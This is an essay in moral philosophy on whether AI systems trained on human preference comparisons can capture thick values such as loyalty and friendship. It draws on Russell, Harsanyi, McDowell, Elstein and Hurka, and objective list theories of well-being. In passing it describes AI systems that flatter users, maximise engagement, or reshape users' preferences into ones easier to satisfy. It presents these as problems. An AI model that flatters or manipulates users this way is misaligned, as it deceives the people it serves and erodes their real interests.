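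In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell counts requests, inaction, artifacts and social structures as behaviour, so wedding speeches and the custom of visiting the sick would be evidence about friendship. He contrasts these machines with the systems that select social media posts to maximise clicks. He argues that those systems learn to make their users' clicking more predictable.

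Russell treats choices as imperfect evidence of preferences. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose, when she had made a mistake. Similarly, a chatbot that saw Ana talk herself out of a friendship should not infer that she wanted to be rid of her friend.

It isn't clear how anyone could find out which of her possible lives a person would prefer. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, describes his suggestion that we imagine her choosing among films of those lives. One objection in the summary is that there are far too many lives to consider, so the machine would have to simplify them, and it is unclear where to start. Russell adds that preferences change. A person may want different things in 2035 than she does today, and a machine might gradually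 shape her preferences into ones it can satisfy more easily. He treats these as open problems.

### Thin output, thick input

A single score can depend on detailed facts about loyalty, just as the single word "guilty" can depend on weeks of evidence. Which reply is "better" for Ana depends on facts about her, her friend and what each reply tells her. The reward model processes the whole reply, including the claim that her friend has shown how little she cares, so it could assess whether the reply is fair to the absent friend before it produces a score.

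Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to treat evaluative concepts as features that feed into a reward function. Here is a toy version with two features:

score = warmth + w × fairness to the friend

Suppose reply A scores 3 for warmth and 0 for fairness, while reply B scores 1 for warmth and 3 for fairness. If w, the weight on fairness, is 0, A's total is 3 and B's is 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will pick A 88% of the time. If w is 1, A's total is still 3 but B's is 4, and the formula predicts that people will pick B 73% of the time. The output is equally thin in both cases, but it reflects fairness, which friends owe each other, only when w is 1.

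A reward model might not need to learn the concept from scratch through comparisons. Developers usually build it from a language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text how people use words such as "betray". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. If so, the comparisons would mainly have to determine how much weight each concept gets. This division between what the model learns from text and what it learns from comparisons will appeal to philosophers who think that a thick concept splits into a description and a thin evaluation.

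Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that treating such concepts as observable features is too simple. To judge whether an act was helpful, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the act furthered it. Being fair to Ana's friend likewise requires considering why the friend might have forgotten. A large network may be able to do this, and having a single output doesn't rule this out. So the argument defeats the claim that a score *cannot* depend on thick concepts, but it doesn't establish whether training on comparisons produces a score that does.

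### Whose idea of friendship?

Gardels had written that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples. In *Human-Compatible AI*, he reports Russell's reply that nobody Russell knew in the field wanted to install one in AI. Russell pointed to a passage in his book *Human Compatible*, where he argues that machines should learn to predict "for each person, which life that person would prefer", while treating their predictions as highly uncertain. He adds that machines could, in principle, keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

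This proposal is appealing because philosophers disagree about how far friends should correct each other. A company that built one of their views into its chatbot would be taking sides on behalf of millions of users. If it followed preferences instead, Ana could have a candid chatbot and her neighbour a gentler one. The underlying principle is Harsanyi's "preference autonomy", which holds that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences.

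The principle needs limits, because people also have preferences about each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions people who want to control others' private behaviour or to see others fail. Ana might want her friend to suffer for the forgotten birthday. Russell accepts such a limit when he says that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing him.

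A more awkward problem arises when the system has helped create the preferences it respects. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that economists protect pluralism by not judging how people should live, but argues that this restraint becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe. If a year of replies like A has led Ana to expect agreement, the company isn't neutral when it defers to her taste for it.

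Some rivals of preferentism are also meant to avoid imposing a way of life. *Full-Stack Alignment* compares its thick models of value to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say. The political argument is therefore a good reason for a company not to impose its own ideal of friendship, but a weaker reason to prefer preferentism to every rival.

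### Mending bad preferences

According to Bronsteen and colleagues, very few philosophers, if any, now accept the desire theory in its simplest form. A thirsty person who mistakes liquid soap for lemonade is not better off for drinking it. The usual response is to count only informed preferences, which Harsanyi defines as those a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Some writers use the term "laundered" preferences for those corrected for biases.

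Imagine Ben, who writes poems and asks a chatbot to praise them every night. He says he wants only flattery from it. But he may take the praise as evidence that he writes well, in which case he would lose interest if he learned that the chatbot praises everybody's poems. Regan's *On Preferences and Promises* (1985) similarly describes a man who wants to go to Chicago to see a friend, not knowing that the friend has moved to Los Angeles. Correcting preferences like these fixes a mistake about means without changing the person's ultimate aim.

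Or perhaps Ben knows how the chatbot works and wishes he could stop. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict in this position. If the addict decides after careful reflection to quit and shows he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be his real preference, even though he seldom resists the drug. Harsanyi also sets aside "spurious" preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, says that people who reflect on the AI they would want to encounter want it to be accurate rather than flattering. A defender of informed preferences could accept this claim, although the paper argues against aligning AI with aggregated preferences.

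The hardest case is when Ben knows all the facts, has thought it over, and still wants flattery for its own sake. Harsanyi would have to say that flattery is good for Ben, since he says that carrying on is good for an addict who decides on reflection to do so. Heathwood sees no reason why full information must remove such a desire, and neither does Gabriel, who cites Hume's view that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can have any end at all. Some desire theorists accept that Ben is no worse off for his unusual desire, though they allow that others may criticise it on moral or aesthetic grounds.

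In Railton's slightly different version, Ben's good is what a fully informed Ben would want for the actual Ben. This deals with a problem James Griffin raised, that someone who would love caviar after a proper education gains nothing from being given it now. The informed Ben might enjoy harsh criticism himself but recommend gentle honesty, because he knows that harshness would make the actual Ben give up poetry. However, he might also despise the actual Ben and wish him ill. We could stipulate that he wants what is good for Ben, but then the theory defines Ben's good as whatever someone who wants Ben's good would want for him, which seems circular.

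Regan doubts that a preference theorist can justify the repair. Ben's only ultimate preferences are his actual ones, so it is unclear how he benefits if others satisfy merely hypothetical preferences and frustrate the ones he has. Answering that he would enjoy life more makes enjoyment the real good. That answer may also be false, because Ben could come to want honest recognition as a poet and never receive it.

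Heathwood offers a way to avoid idealising preferences. Getting the flattery he wants is good for Ben in itself, but it is bad for him overall if it frustrates enough of his other desires, such as wanting his friends to go on showing him their work. This works well for most real users, because few people want only one thing. But if Ben wanted *only* flattery, he would have no other desires for it to frustrate.

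### Does the repair need thick concepts?

*Full-Stack Alignment* objects that each of these repairs relies on something outside the theory. Preferences alone don't determine what counts as "full information" or which conditions distort a choice. The paper argues that people have to decide these questions using judgments about flourishing and authenticity.

Ana chose reply A while she was hurt. To launder that choice, someone must first decide whether her hurt distorted her judgment, as alcohol might, or was a fitting response to neglect, and one she was right to act on. The answer depends partly on how much a birthday matters between old friends, which we were supposed to learn from her preference.

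A defender can answer the point about information by including all of it. On one standard version that Heathwood describes, the informed person knows and vividly appreciates all the non-evaluative facts, so no norm is needed to pick out the important ones. This works as a definition of welfare, but it doesn't help a company much, because no rater can take in all the facts and someone has to choose which ones to show. *Full-Stack Alignment* makes a related point about choosing questions. To find out whether a person values integrity, one might ask whether she would tell an unkind truth or keep a promise under pressure, but only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask this.

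To deal with distortion, the defender can propose that the company ask Ana, when she is calm, whether she wants the choices she makes in anger to count. That uses only her preferences, including her preferences about preferences. But *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that when preferences come in several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. Ana may dismiss her angry choices when she is calm, but when she is angry she may think that her calmer self puts up with too much. And Heathwood notes that some people never form attitudes towards their own desires.

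The defender's best answer is probably to accept some norms that don't come from preferences, but only norms of good deliberation in general. These require a person to be informed, sober and free from manipulation, and none of them is specific to friendship. A court can likewise check that a witness is sober without knowing anything about the case. This answer seems right for Ben's false belief about the chatbot. It works less well for hurt or love, which can cloud a person's judgment or improve it, depending on what is being judged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out a gap. If Ben's tastes have drifted over a year of flattery, his new preferences may be no less informed than his old ones, so requiring him to be informed doesn't settle which preferences should count.

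If the objection succeeds, preferences are not enough, but much of the view would still hold. Internalism could still rule out supposed benefits that don't appeal to Ana even when she is calm and well informed. Her preferences would still be important evidence about what is good for her, and they could settle how candid she wants her chatbot to be. The objection wouldn't affect the argument about thin output, because that argument doesn't depend on where the relevant norms come from.

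### From ideal preferences to recorded choices

Bronsteen and colleagues recount how economists first used preferences as a stand-in for happiness because they could observe choices but not happiness. Over the twentieth century, many economists and philosophers came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as well-being itself. Companies likewise use raters' comparisons partly because they can collect them, and they could easily make a similar mistake by treating the measure as the thing it stands for. Companies can store a rater's clicks, but nobody can directly observe Harsanyi's informed preferences, which are theoretical constructs.

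The argument from welfare supports ideal preferences only, or at most Ana's deepest actual desires. It excludes a false friend because it depends on whether Ana really has a friend. A comparison records which text a reader chose, and a reader can choose a text because it sounds like someone who cares. Measures of use, such as return visits, are even further from what the theory needs. Heathwood cites L. W. Sumner's view that only what a person finds truly appealing has a plausible connection with her welfare, and a return visit may show only a disposition to come back.

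Russell's argument about scope doesn't justify using raters' comparisons as a standard either. His argument is about preferences between complete futures, but raters only choose between replies, so on his view their choices are at most evidence of what people prefer.

The political argument favours real choices over ideal ones, as long as they are the user's own. The more a company corrects Ben's preferences, the more it decides for him how he should live, so correcting preferences helps the argument from welfare but weakens the political one. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their flourishing, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is. The political argument also gives little support to pooling contractors' comparisons, since the majority's taste would then decide what Ana gets. *Toward a Theory of Value in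 AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods for also treating preferences as static.

Only the argument about thin output applies directly to comparisons as companies now collect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters usually judge which reply better meets a particular standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, so thick considerations can enter the judgment before anyone records a choice. They conclude that a system can learn a standard from preference data, but that the preferences are not themselves the standard.

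There is some evidence that people's choices can reward more than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who read advice on dilemmas favoured an AI advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from theirs. Reply B could appeal to Ana in the same way if it started from how much she values the friendship. But the participants were considering written dilemmas and were probably calmer than Ana. The paper also cites earlier work in which people favoured AI responses that agreed with them.

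## The case that preferences leave out thick content

The toy reward model in the argument about thin output had one number for a reply's fairness to the friend and a weight that people's choices could determine. This assumes that a thick concept can be separated into a description of the facts and a verdict on them. If it can, a company could get the description from ordinary text and the verdict from raters. In a 1981 paper, the philosopher John McDowell argued that evaluative concepts can't be separated this way. Critics of current AI training have a similar worry that a large collection of verdicts leaves out what the verdicts were about.

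### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that someone who calls an act cruel expresses an attitude towards it and does not state a fact. Non-cognitivists still have to explain why people apply "cruel" fairly consistently. A natural explanation is that the word picks out some neutral feature of acts, which speakers then condemn. McDowell asks whether anybody could learn to spot the feature without understanding the condemnation. Applied to loyalty, the argument runs as follows:

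1. Suppose "loyal" splits into a neutral description, which settles which acts count as loyal, and a favourable attitude towards those acts.
2. Then an outsider could learn the description by itself. She could predict which new acts a community would call loyal without sharing its admiration for loyalty, or even trying to make sense of it.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So "loyal" does not split in this way.

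The third step is the controversial one. Suppose an outsider spends a year writing down every act that Ana's circle calls loyal. Her list includes a woman who kept a friend's secret and another who revealed one because the friend was in danger. It also includes a man who lent his friend money and another who refused to lend to a friend who gambles. If the outsider doesn't know what these people see in friendship, it is hard to see how she could tell which new acts they would call loyal.

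Bernard Williams, who took up the argument, thought that an anthropologist could learn a foreign virtue word without sharing the values behind it, as long as she could "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that it is unclear what this imaginative grasp amounts to. It has to be less than sharing the values but more than knowing a neutral equivalent of the word.

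R. M. Hare thought the third step was false. He described a "hard-bitten person" who does not value kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. This person can therefore predict that they will also call someone new kind if he has very similar qualities. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes these qualities are neutral, which is the point in dispute. The new case may resemble the old ones only in ways that matter to someone who understands why people value kindness. Blomberg considers this a stand-off between intuitions but puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare needs a neutral equivalent for every thick concept and a single exception would refute him.

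### Shapelessness

The argument works only against people who accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Descriptive Equivalence, the assumption that for every thick concept, someone has or could acquire a purely non-evaluative description that applies to exactly the same things. The description need not be part of the word's meaning. "Water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance, yet people used the word "water" competently for centuries before they knew any chemistry. Some long neutral description might match "loyal" in the same way, although no speaker could state it.

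To exclude this possibility, McDowell's followers rely on a stronger thesis called shapelessness. It holds that the things an evaluative concept applies to share no real similarity that can be understood in non-evaluative terms, and that no future discovery will reveal one. Loyal acts would then resemble each other only in evaluative ways. Loyalty could still depend on the facts, so that two acts alike in every non-evaluative respect would be equally loyal. But even a complete list of loyal acts, described in non-evaluative terms, would not show a reader how to apply the concept to new cases.

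Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) describes another possible explanation, which is that a neutral pattern exists but is too difficult for a person to detect without going through the evaluations. Roberts also points out that McDowell's remarks concern evaluative concepts in general, including "good". If shapelessness applies that widely, "better" would be as hard for an outsider to learn as "loyal", and shapelessness would give no special reason to distrust thin concepts. *Shapelessness in context* argues that, insofar as the thesis is plausible, general factors unrelated to evaluation explain it, in which case many non-evaluative words would be shapeless too.

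Shapelessness is also different from inseparability, the view that a thick concept has no distinct evaluative and descriptive parts. People often cite McDowell's argument in support of inseparability, but it defeats only accounts on which a neutral description fixes what the word applies to. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument would threaten even someone who accepts inseparability if she also thought such a description existed. Someone who thinks the parts are distinct can avoid the argument by denying that there is such a description.

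### Building loyalty out of simpler parts

In 1992, Stephen Burton proposed that a thick term means "good (or bad) in virtue of some particular instance of" a description. A courageous act, for example, is good because of the particular way in which someone holds firm despite serious danger to herself. Not every instance of holding firm is good, so an outsider who can recognise risk-taking still won't know which acts are courageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what determines which instances qualify. If nobody can answer without already understanding courage, the analysis is circular.

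Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, offer two patterns of analysis. In the first, the description is only partly filled in. To call a distribution of goods just is to say that it is good because of some feature of how it distributes things, without saying which feature. An egalitarian and someone who wants to reward merit can therefore disagree about justice while using the same concept. The second pattern, for virtues and vices, places another evaluation inside the description. Their analysis of courage comes to this:

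An act is courageous if and only if

- it is good;
- the person doing it accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of something good enough to outweigh that harm; and
- this feature makes any act that has it good.

The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they accepted death to preserve Greek civilisation, but a man who would rather die than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. Distinguishing the two requires judging what is worth dying for. As McDowell expected, an outsider who makes no such judgments will fail to tell them apart, even though the analysis of courage uses only neutral description and thin words such as "good".

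Elstein and Hurka do not analyse loyalty. They do say that integrity involves sticking to a significantly good goal despite temptations and distractions, which suggests a first attempt:

An act is loyal if and only if

- it is good;
- the person doing it stands by someone with whom she has a relationship worth keeping, although this costs her something or she is tempted to do otherwise; and
- this feature makes any act that has it good.

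Here "worth keeping" is the inner evaluation, and "stands by" is only partly filled in. That seems right for Ana, since she and her friend could both value loyalty but disagree about whether it requires remembering birthdays. The analysis works badly for a gangster who goes to prison rather than inform on his boss. Many people would call him loyal without thinking his act was good or the relationship worth keeping. We could weaken "good" to "good in one respect" and require only that he *believes* the relationship is worth keeping. Elstein and Hurka leave a similar question open for integrity. It is also hard to say what standing by someone involves without describing what a loyal friend would do.

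One failed definition doesn't show that loyalty has no definition, and Elstein and Hurka call their own analyses sketches. Still, those analyses show that someone can accept the outsider's failure and believe that thick concepts consist of description and thin evaluation. This is only partly encouraging for a company that collects thin verdicts, because the analysis above requires a verdict on whether a relationship is worth keeping, and raters judge a chatbot's reply. When a rater prefers reply A, nobody can tell from that choice whether she thought Ana's friendship was worth keeping.

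### Is a reward model an outsider?

A reward model seems to be in much the same position as McDowell's outsider. It learns from insiders' verdicts and then has to handle new cases, and it presumably has no friendships of its own. Suppose a company trained one on thousands of stories that people had labelled "loyal" or "disloyal", and its labels then matched people's on stories quite unlike those in its training data. Whether this would refute shapelessness depends on what kind of similarity the model had learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shapelessness is false insofar as someone can master evaluative terms through non-evaluative similarities.

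On one reading, the model's success refutes the thesis. The network does arithmetic on strings of symbols, and no step of the arithmetic requires admiration for anyone, so the pattern it has found must be neutral. This fits the possibility Roberts raises, that a pattern existed all along but was too complicated for people to detect. A network with billions of adjustable weights might detect it.

A defender of shapelessness can answer that the weights are the wrong kind of description. The thesis concerns similarities that we could understand independently of the evaluation, and nobody can see what loyal acts have in common by looking at billions of numbers. Philosophers debated this earlier with much smaller networks. Jonathan Dancy, in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), denies that people who learn moral concepts from examples must be picking up the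 sort of similarity that general principles require. Blomberg reports that Dancy pointed to neural networks to show how a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. Marcello Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses simple networks that classify moral cases to cast doubt on that suggestion. The paper relies on the idea of a "surveyable standard", one of limited length and complexity. A large reward model can apply the word "loyal" correctly without giving anyone such a standard.

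The other reading is that the reward model learned from insiders. It usually starts from a language model trained on novels, advice columns and arguments between friends, where insiders call acts loyal, dispute each other's examples and explain why they care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models learn the role a word plays among other words. A reward model may therefore have picked up an evaluative similarity from people who could see it, much as Williams's anthropologist does. If so, its success is compatible with shapelessness. But Blomberg's objection applies here too. Unless someone explains what grasping the evaluative point involves, a defender of shapelessness could credit any success to an "evaluative similarity", and no result would count against the thesis.

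To help separate the two readings, researchers could train a network from scratch on neutral records of behaviour, such as who visited whom and who paid for what, along with labels for loyal and disloyal acts but no other human commentary. Success on new kinds of cases would be strong evidence against shapelessness. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might just have needed more data. An ordinary language model wouldn't work for this test, because so much of what people write about each other is evaluative, even apparently factual reports such as "she abandoned him".

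The second reading seems closer to the truth about current reward models, given how much human commentary they start from. Either reading is good news for a company, because on both a machine can learn to apply the word "loyal" to new cases, and McDowell's argument doesn't show otherwise. The remaining difficulty is that real raters only mark one reply as better than another, whereas people in the imagined study labelled acts as loyal or disloyal. A reward model could therefore detect loyalty and still give it little weight, because the raters were mostly rewarding something else.

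### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In their critique of AI practice, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons, rather than having them as basic facts that a choice simply uncovers. A reason may be a desire to avoid pain, a judgment that a film is artistic enough to be worth seeing, or a decision to pursue a certain career. Standard decision theory recognises only beliefs and desires, but this doesn't get rid of thick concepts, because desires are about something. If Ana wants to be honest with her friend, she needs the concept of honesty to act on that desire.

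Reasons matter for training because a system has to respond to situations that nobody has rated. Suppose two raters both chose reply A, one because she thought a friend of twenty years should have remembered the birthday, and the other because she found reply B preachy. Given a third reply that defends the friend without preaching, the second rater may well prefer it to A, but the first probably won't. Their recorded choices are identical, so those choices alone don't help anyone predict this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that without the reasons, we are unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse.

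This doesn't require people to deliberate before every choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many choices are habitual, and that a reason may justify an action without having caused it.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, argues that records of preferences mix people's values with everything else that affects their choices, including addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A person who opens a companion app every night may treasure the conversations, or she may have a habit she would like to break. The paper also describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement metrics for a recommender system, then daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. Laundering the preferences would remove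 some of the distortions, but only with norms that come from outside the preferences.

The other complaint is that a ranking contains no justification. Someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after her health in order to be there for her children, but a ranking of her preferences leaves out these reasons. If Ana and her friend argue about birthdays, each can give reasons and might persuade the other. A ranking would show only that one of them cares about birthdays more, as if they liked different flavours of ice cream. The paper makes the same point about the rejection of slavery, which looks like an arbitrary change of taste if we consider only what people preferred before and after.

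The first complaint is convincing about single choices. But if preferences can carry information about anything, they can carry information about values too, and many choices in varied situations might reveal more. The second complaint is true of a bare ranking, but a reward model is also trained on the text of both replies. It normally isn't given the rater's reason for choosing, so it can only estimate which of the many differences between the replies mattered to her.

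### Anderson and MacIntyre on what a ranking can't express

Elizabeth Anderson, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We love our friends, respect strangers, appreciate paintings and use taxis, and each way of valuing involves its own feelings and conduct. Suppose Ana's friend offered her fifty pounds to make up for the birthday. Ana might be glad of the money, but she would probably be insulted, because friends pay each other for broken vases, not for hurt feelings. A ranking can show that Ana values her friend more than her car, but not that she values them in different ways.

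A preferentist might reply that the options can specify how someone or something is valued. Ana presumably prefers a friend who loves her to one who merely finds her useful, and the mathematics allows us to record this. That seems correct, but whoever writes the options must already be able to tell love from use. The thick concepts would then come from the descriptions of the options, not the ranking. In a chatbot's training data, the options are two pieces of text, with no record of whether a rater took reply A as a sign of respect for Ana or enjoyed it as gossip.

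Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) argues that only people with experience of a practice can properly judge the goods internal to it. By "practices" MacIntyre means complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming and physics. He imagines an adult who gives a child sweets for playing chess and extra sweets for winning. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he has good reason to cheat whenever he can get away with it. But if he comes to enjoy the particular kind of analysis and competition that chess offers, he would defeat his own purpose by cheating. MacIntyre calls these special satisfactions internal goods, and he calls the sweets an external good because the child could get them in many other ways.

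Hearts and return visits are external goods in this sense. A chatbot can earn them by helping Ana with her friendship or by flattering her. MacIntyre's point about experience also counts against relying on contractors, who may know a lot about friendship but have no experience of Ana's.

It isn't obvious that friendship is a practice in MacIntyre's sense. He counts making and sustaining family life as one, so friendship could reasonably count too. But if friends settle many of their terms between themselves, as Phelan suggests, they have fewer shared standards than chess players do. MacIntyre may also exaggerate the need for experience. People learn from novels about kinds of friendship they have never had, and language models have processed a great many novels. Even if he is right, a preferentist could give more weight to the preferences of people who have experienced the friendship. This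 would be a reason to ask Ana rather than a contractor, but she could still answer by choosing between two replies.

### What AI researchers mean by "values"

These criticisms would matter less if researchers usually explained how preferences relate to values. Andrew Smart and colleagues checked whether they do in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, published in August 2026. They started from four well-known papers, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 in which values were a central topic. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

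| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Had a thin conception of values | 66% | 52.8% |
| Had a thick conception of values | 3% | 52.8% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |

The figures for thin and thick are much less reliable than the figure for preferences. Annotators could answer "thin", "thick" or "not applicable", and they agreed only about half the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.24. They discussed some of their disagreements but did not resolve them all.

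Smart and colleagues also use "thick" differently from Williams. Following Clifford Geertz, they call a conception of values thick if it is descriptive and situated in a social context. Many of the papers they read rely on the slogan "helpful, honest and harmless". "Honest" is a thick concept in Williams's sense, yet a paper that adopted the slogan without reference to a particular society could count as thin in the survey. So the 3% figure doesn't measure how often researchers use thick ethical concepts.

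The choice of papers probably raised the figure for preferences. Three of the four starting papers trained systems on human preferences with reinforcement learning, and researchers who cite them are likely to work on similar methods. The sample also ends in 2024, so it excludes the 2026 graders that judge replies against a written constitution or a list of separate criteria. Researchers can also use preferences as a stand-in for values without believing the two are the same, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

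## The case that friendship is good whether or not it is preferred

Objective list theorists think that having a real friend makes a person's life better in itself, and that wanting one is at most a sign that friends are good for people. Even researchers who distinguish values from preferences may assume instead that whatever is good for a person is good because they want it, or would want it if they knew more.

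### What the lists contain

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes objective list theories from hedonism and the desire-fulfilment theory. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things, as White reports them, include moral goodness, rational activity, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Friendship is not among them, but the bad things include being betrayed, manipulated and deceived, all of which a false friend may do to someone.

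Later lists nearly always include friendship. John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) counts it among the "basic goods". Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) lists loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Reichlin's *The Desirability of the Good* (2025) finds friendship, knowledge and achievement on every list, but disagreement about religion, play and virtue.

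Fletcher distinguishes listing the things that are good for people from explaining why they are good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong acts, while the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them explains why they are wrong without listing them. Fletcher classes the desire-fulfilment theory as an explanation, since it doesn't identify any goods until we know what people want. Hedonism is a list with a single item, pleasure. Like longer lists, it implies that something can be good for people who don't want it, which people find troubling. If an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul feels some anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him.

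A desire theorist and a list theorist could therefore agree that friendship is good for almost everyone and disagree only about why. Philosophers test whether that disagreement matters in practice by looking for cases in which someone wants friendship without having it, or has it without wanting it.

### The experience machine and the false friend

Robert Nozick's best-known case, from 1974, is a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. In the 1989 version, she enters for life, forgets that she entered, and can have the experience of loving someone and being loved in return. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, states the argument that hedonism is false because it implies that plugging in would be best for a person, when it would not be.

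Philosophers often take Nozick to be relying on what people want. He denied this, and wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it—that is why we desire it". He was therefore arguing against the desire theory as well as hedonism.

Other philosophers make the point without a machine. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. His life feels the same to him as it would if he really were loved, yet most readers think a man who really is loved has the better life. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, cites a similar case from T. M. Scanlon, about someone whose supposed friends secretly despise him.

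It is less clear how much these reactions prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study refused to plug in, and 71% in another. But when a researcher asked people to imagine already being in the machine, only 13% chose to leave. In a version about a stranger who had already spent half her life plugged in, 55% thought she should choose the machine. Much of the original refusal may therefore come from people's attachment to the life they already have.

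Bramble answers that the choice was only ever a way to prompt a judgment. We can ask directly whether plugging in would be best for someone, and most people still think it wouldn't be. Hawkins adds the complication that people refuse for reasons unrelated to their own good. She would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she would want to know this even if it did her no good.

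The false-friend cases seem better evidence than the experience machine, because most people know what it is like to misjudge a friend. They are still far from decisive, because when participants judged the well-being of a cheerful man whose family despised him, they relied mainly on his cheerfulness.

If the businessman is worse off, he may be suffering a positive harm, as Parfit's list of bad things suggests, or he may only lack a good. Rice, in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, argues that false beliefs and unhealthy relationships are not harms in themselves, though they can have bad effects or keep a person from the real good. If Rice is right, a companion app that falsely appears to care does no harm merely by being a false friend, and the important question is whether it replaces real friends. On Parfit's list, the deception itself could count against the app.

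### Someone who no longer wants friends

A desire theorist can agree about the businessman, provided the businessman wants people to love him and not just to act as if they do. The theories differ when someone lacks that desire. Bramble notes that some people say they would happily plug into the experience machine. On the desire theory, the machine may well be best for them, but Bramble finds that we tend to think they are making a mistake, and not just about their own preferences.

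Suppose Clara moves to a new city and loses touch with her friends. She is lonely for a year, then gets used to it, starts talking to a companion app every night, and no longer wants friends. She now has everything she wants. Heathwood concedes that a person who has adapted her desires in this way seems to be in an unfortunate situation, and that the desire theory may be unable to explain why.

Parfit describes a more extreme case, in which someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and promises you an ample supply. If your life goes better with each desire you fulfil, you should accept, but Parfit expects that few people would. He concludes that a desire theorist should count only desires about one's life as a whole, or large parts of it. This restriction avoids the conclusion that you should accept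 the drug, but it helps with Clara's case only if she still wants, on the whole, a life with friends in it.

The desire theorist could instead ask what Clara would want if she vividly remembered having a friend. Perhaps she would want friends again. Reichlin thinks many shy people go through something like this, since they don't want friendship until someone persuades them to try it, and then find it improves their lives. But if even a vivid memory would leave Clara indifferent, a desire theorist must say she is missing nothing, while a list theorist must say she is missing a great deal. Few people may be in that position, but a company that trains its app on Clara's return visits has to care about such cases, because the app may have helped make her indifferent.

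### Objections and replies

Critics say the list is arbitrary, because nothing explains why friendship is on it and stamp collecting is not. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists can't explain why getting what one wants is. We can also test whether an item belongs on the list by imagining two people whose lives contain exactly the same goods, then giving one of them an extra friend. If she seems no better off, we have some reason to remove friendship from the list.

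Reichlin tries to give a positive explanation. The items on the list are good because they are desirable, and something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

- most people want it most of the time
- most people who get it are glad of it, even if they had not wanted it
- the satisfaction it gives lasts
- people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it
- people miss it deeply when they lose it

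These conditions fit friendship well, and they exclude revenge, whose satisfaction is brief. They might also admit things Reichlin would want to exclude. If most people came to want companion apps, enjoyed them for years and grieved when the company behind them closed, imitation friendship would seem to meet the conditions. Reichlin could answer that desirability rests on basic features of human nature, and that human beings are social animals who need each other. But then the argument would depend mainly on that claim about human nature, and the five conditions would only be evidence for it.

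Railton's internalism about well-being raises a harder objection. He called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage her at all. William Lauinger, in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, points out that when people say something is good for you whether you like it or not, they are usually talking about means. A patient may hate her medicine, but she wants the health it brings.

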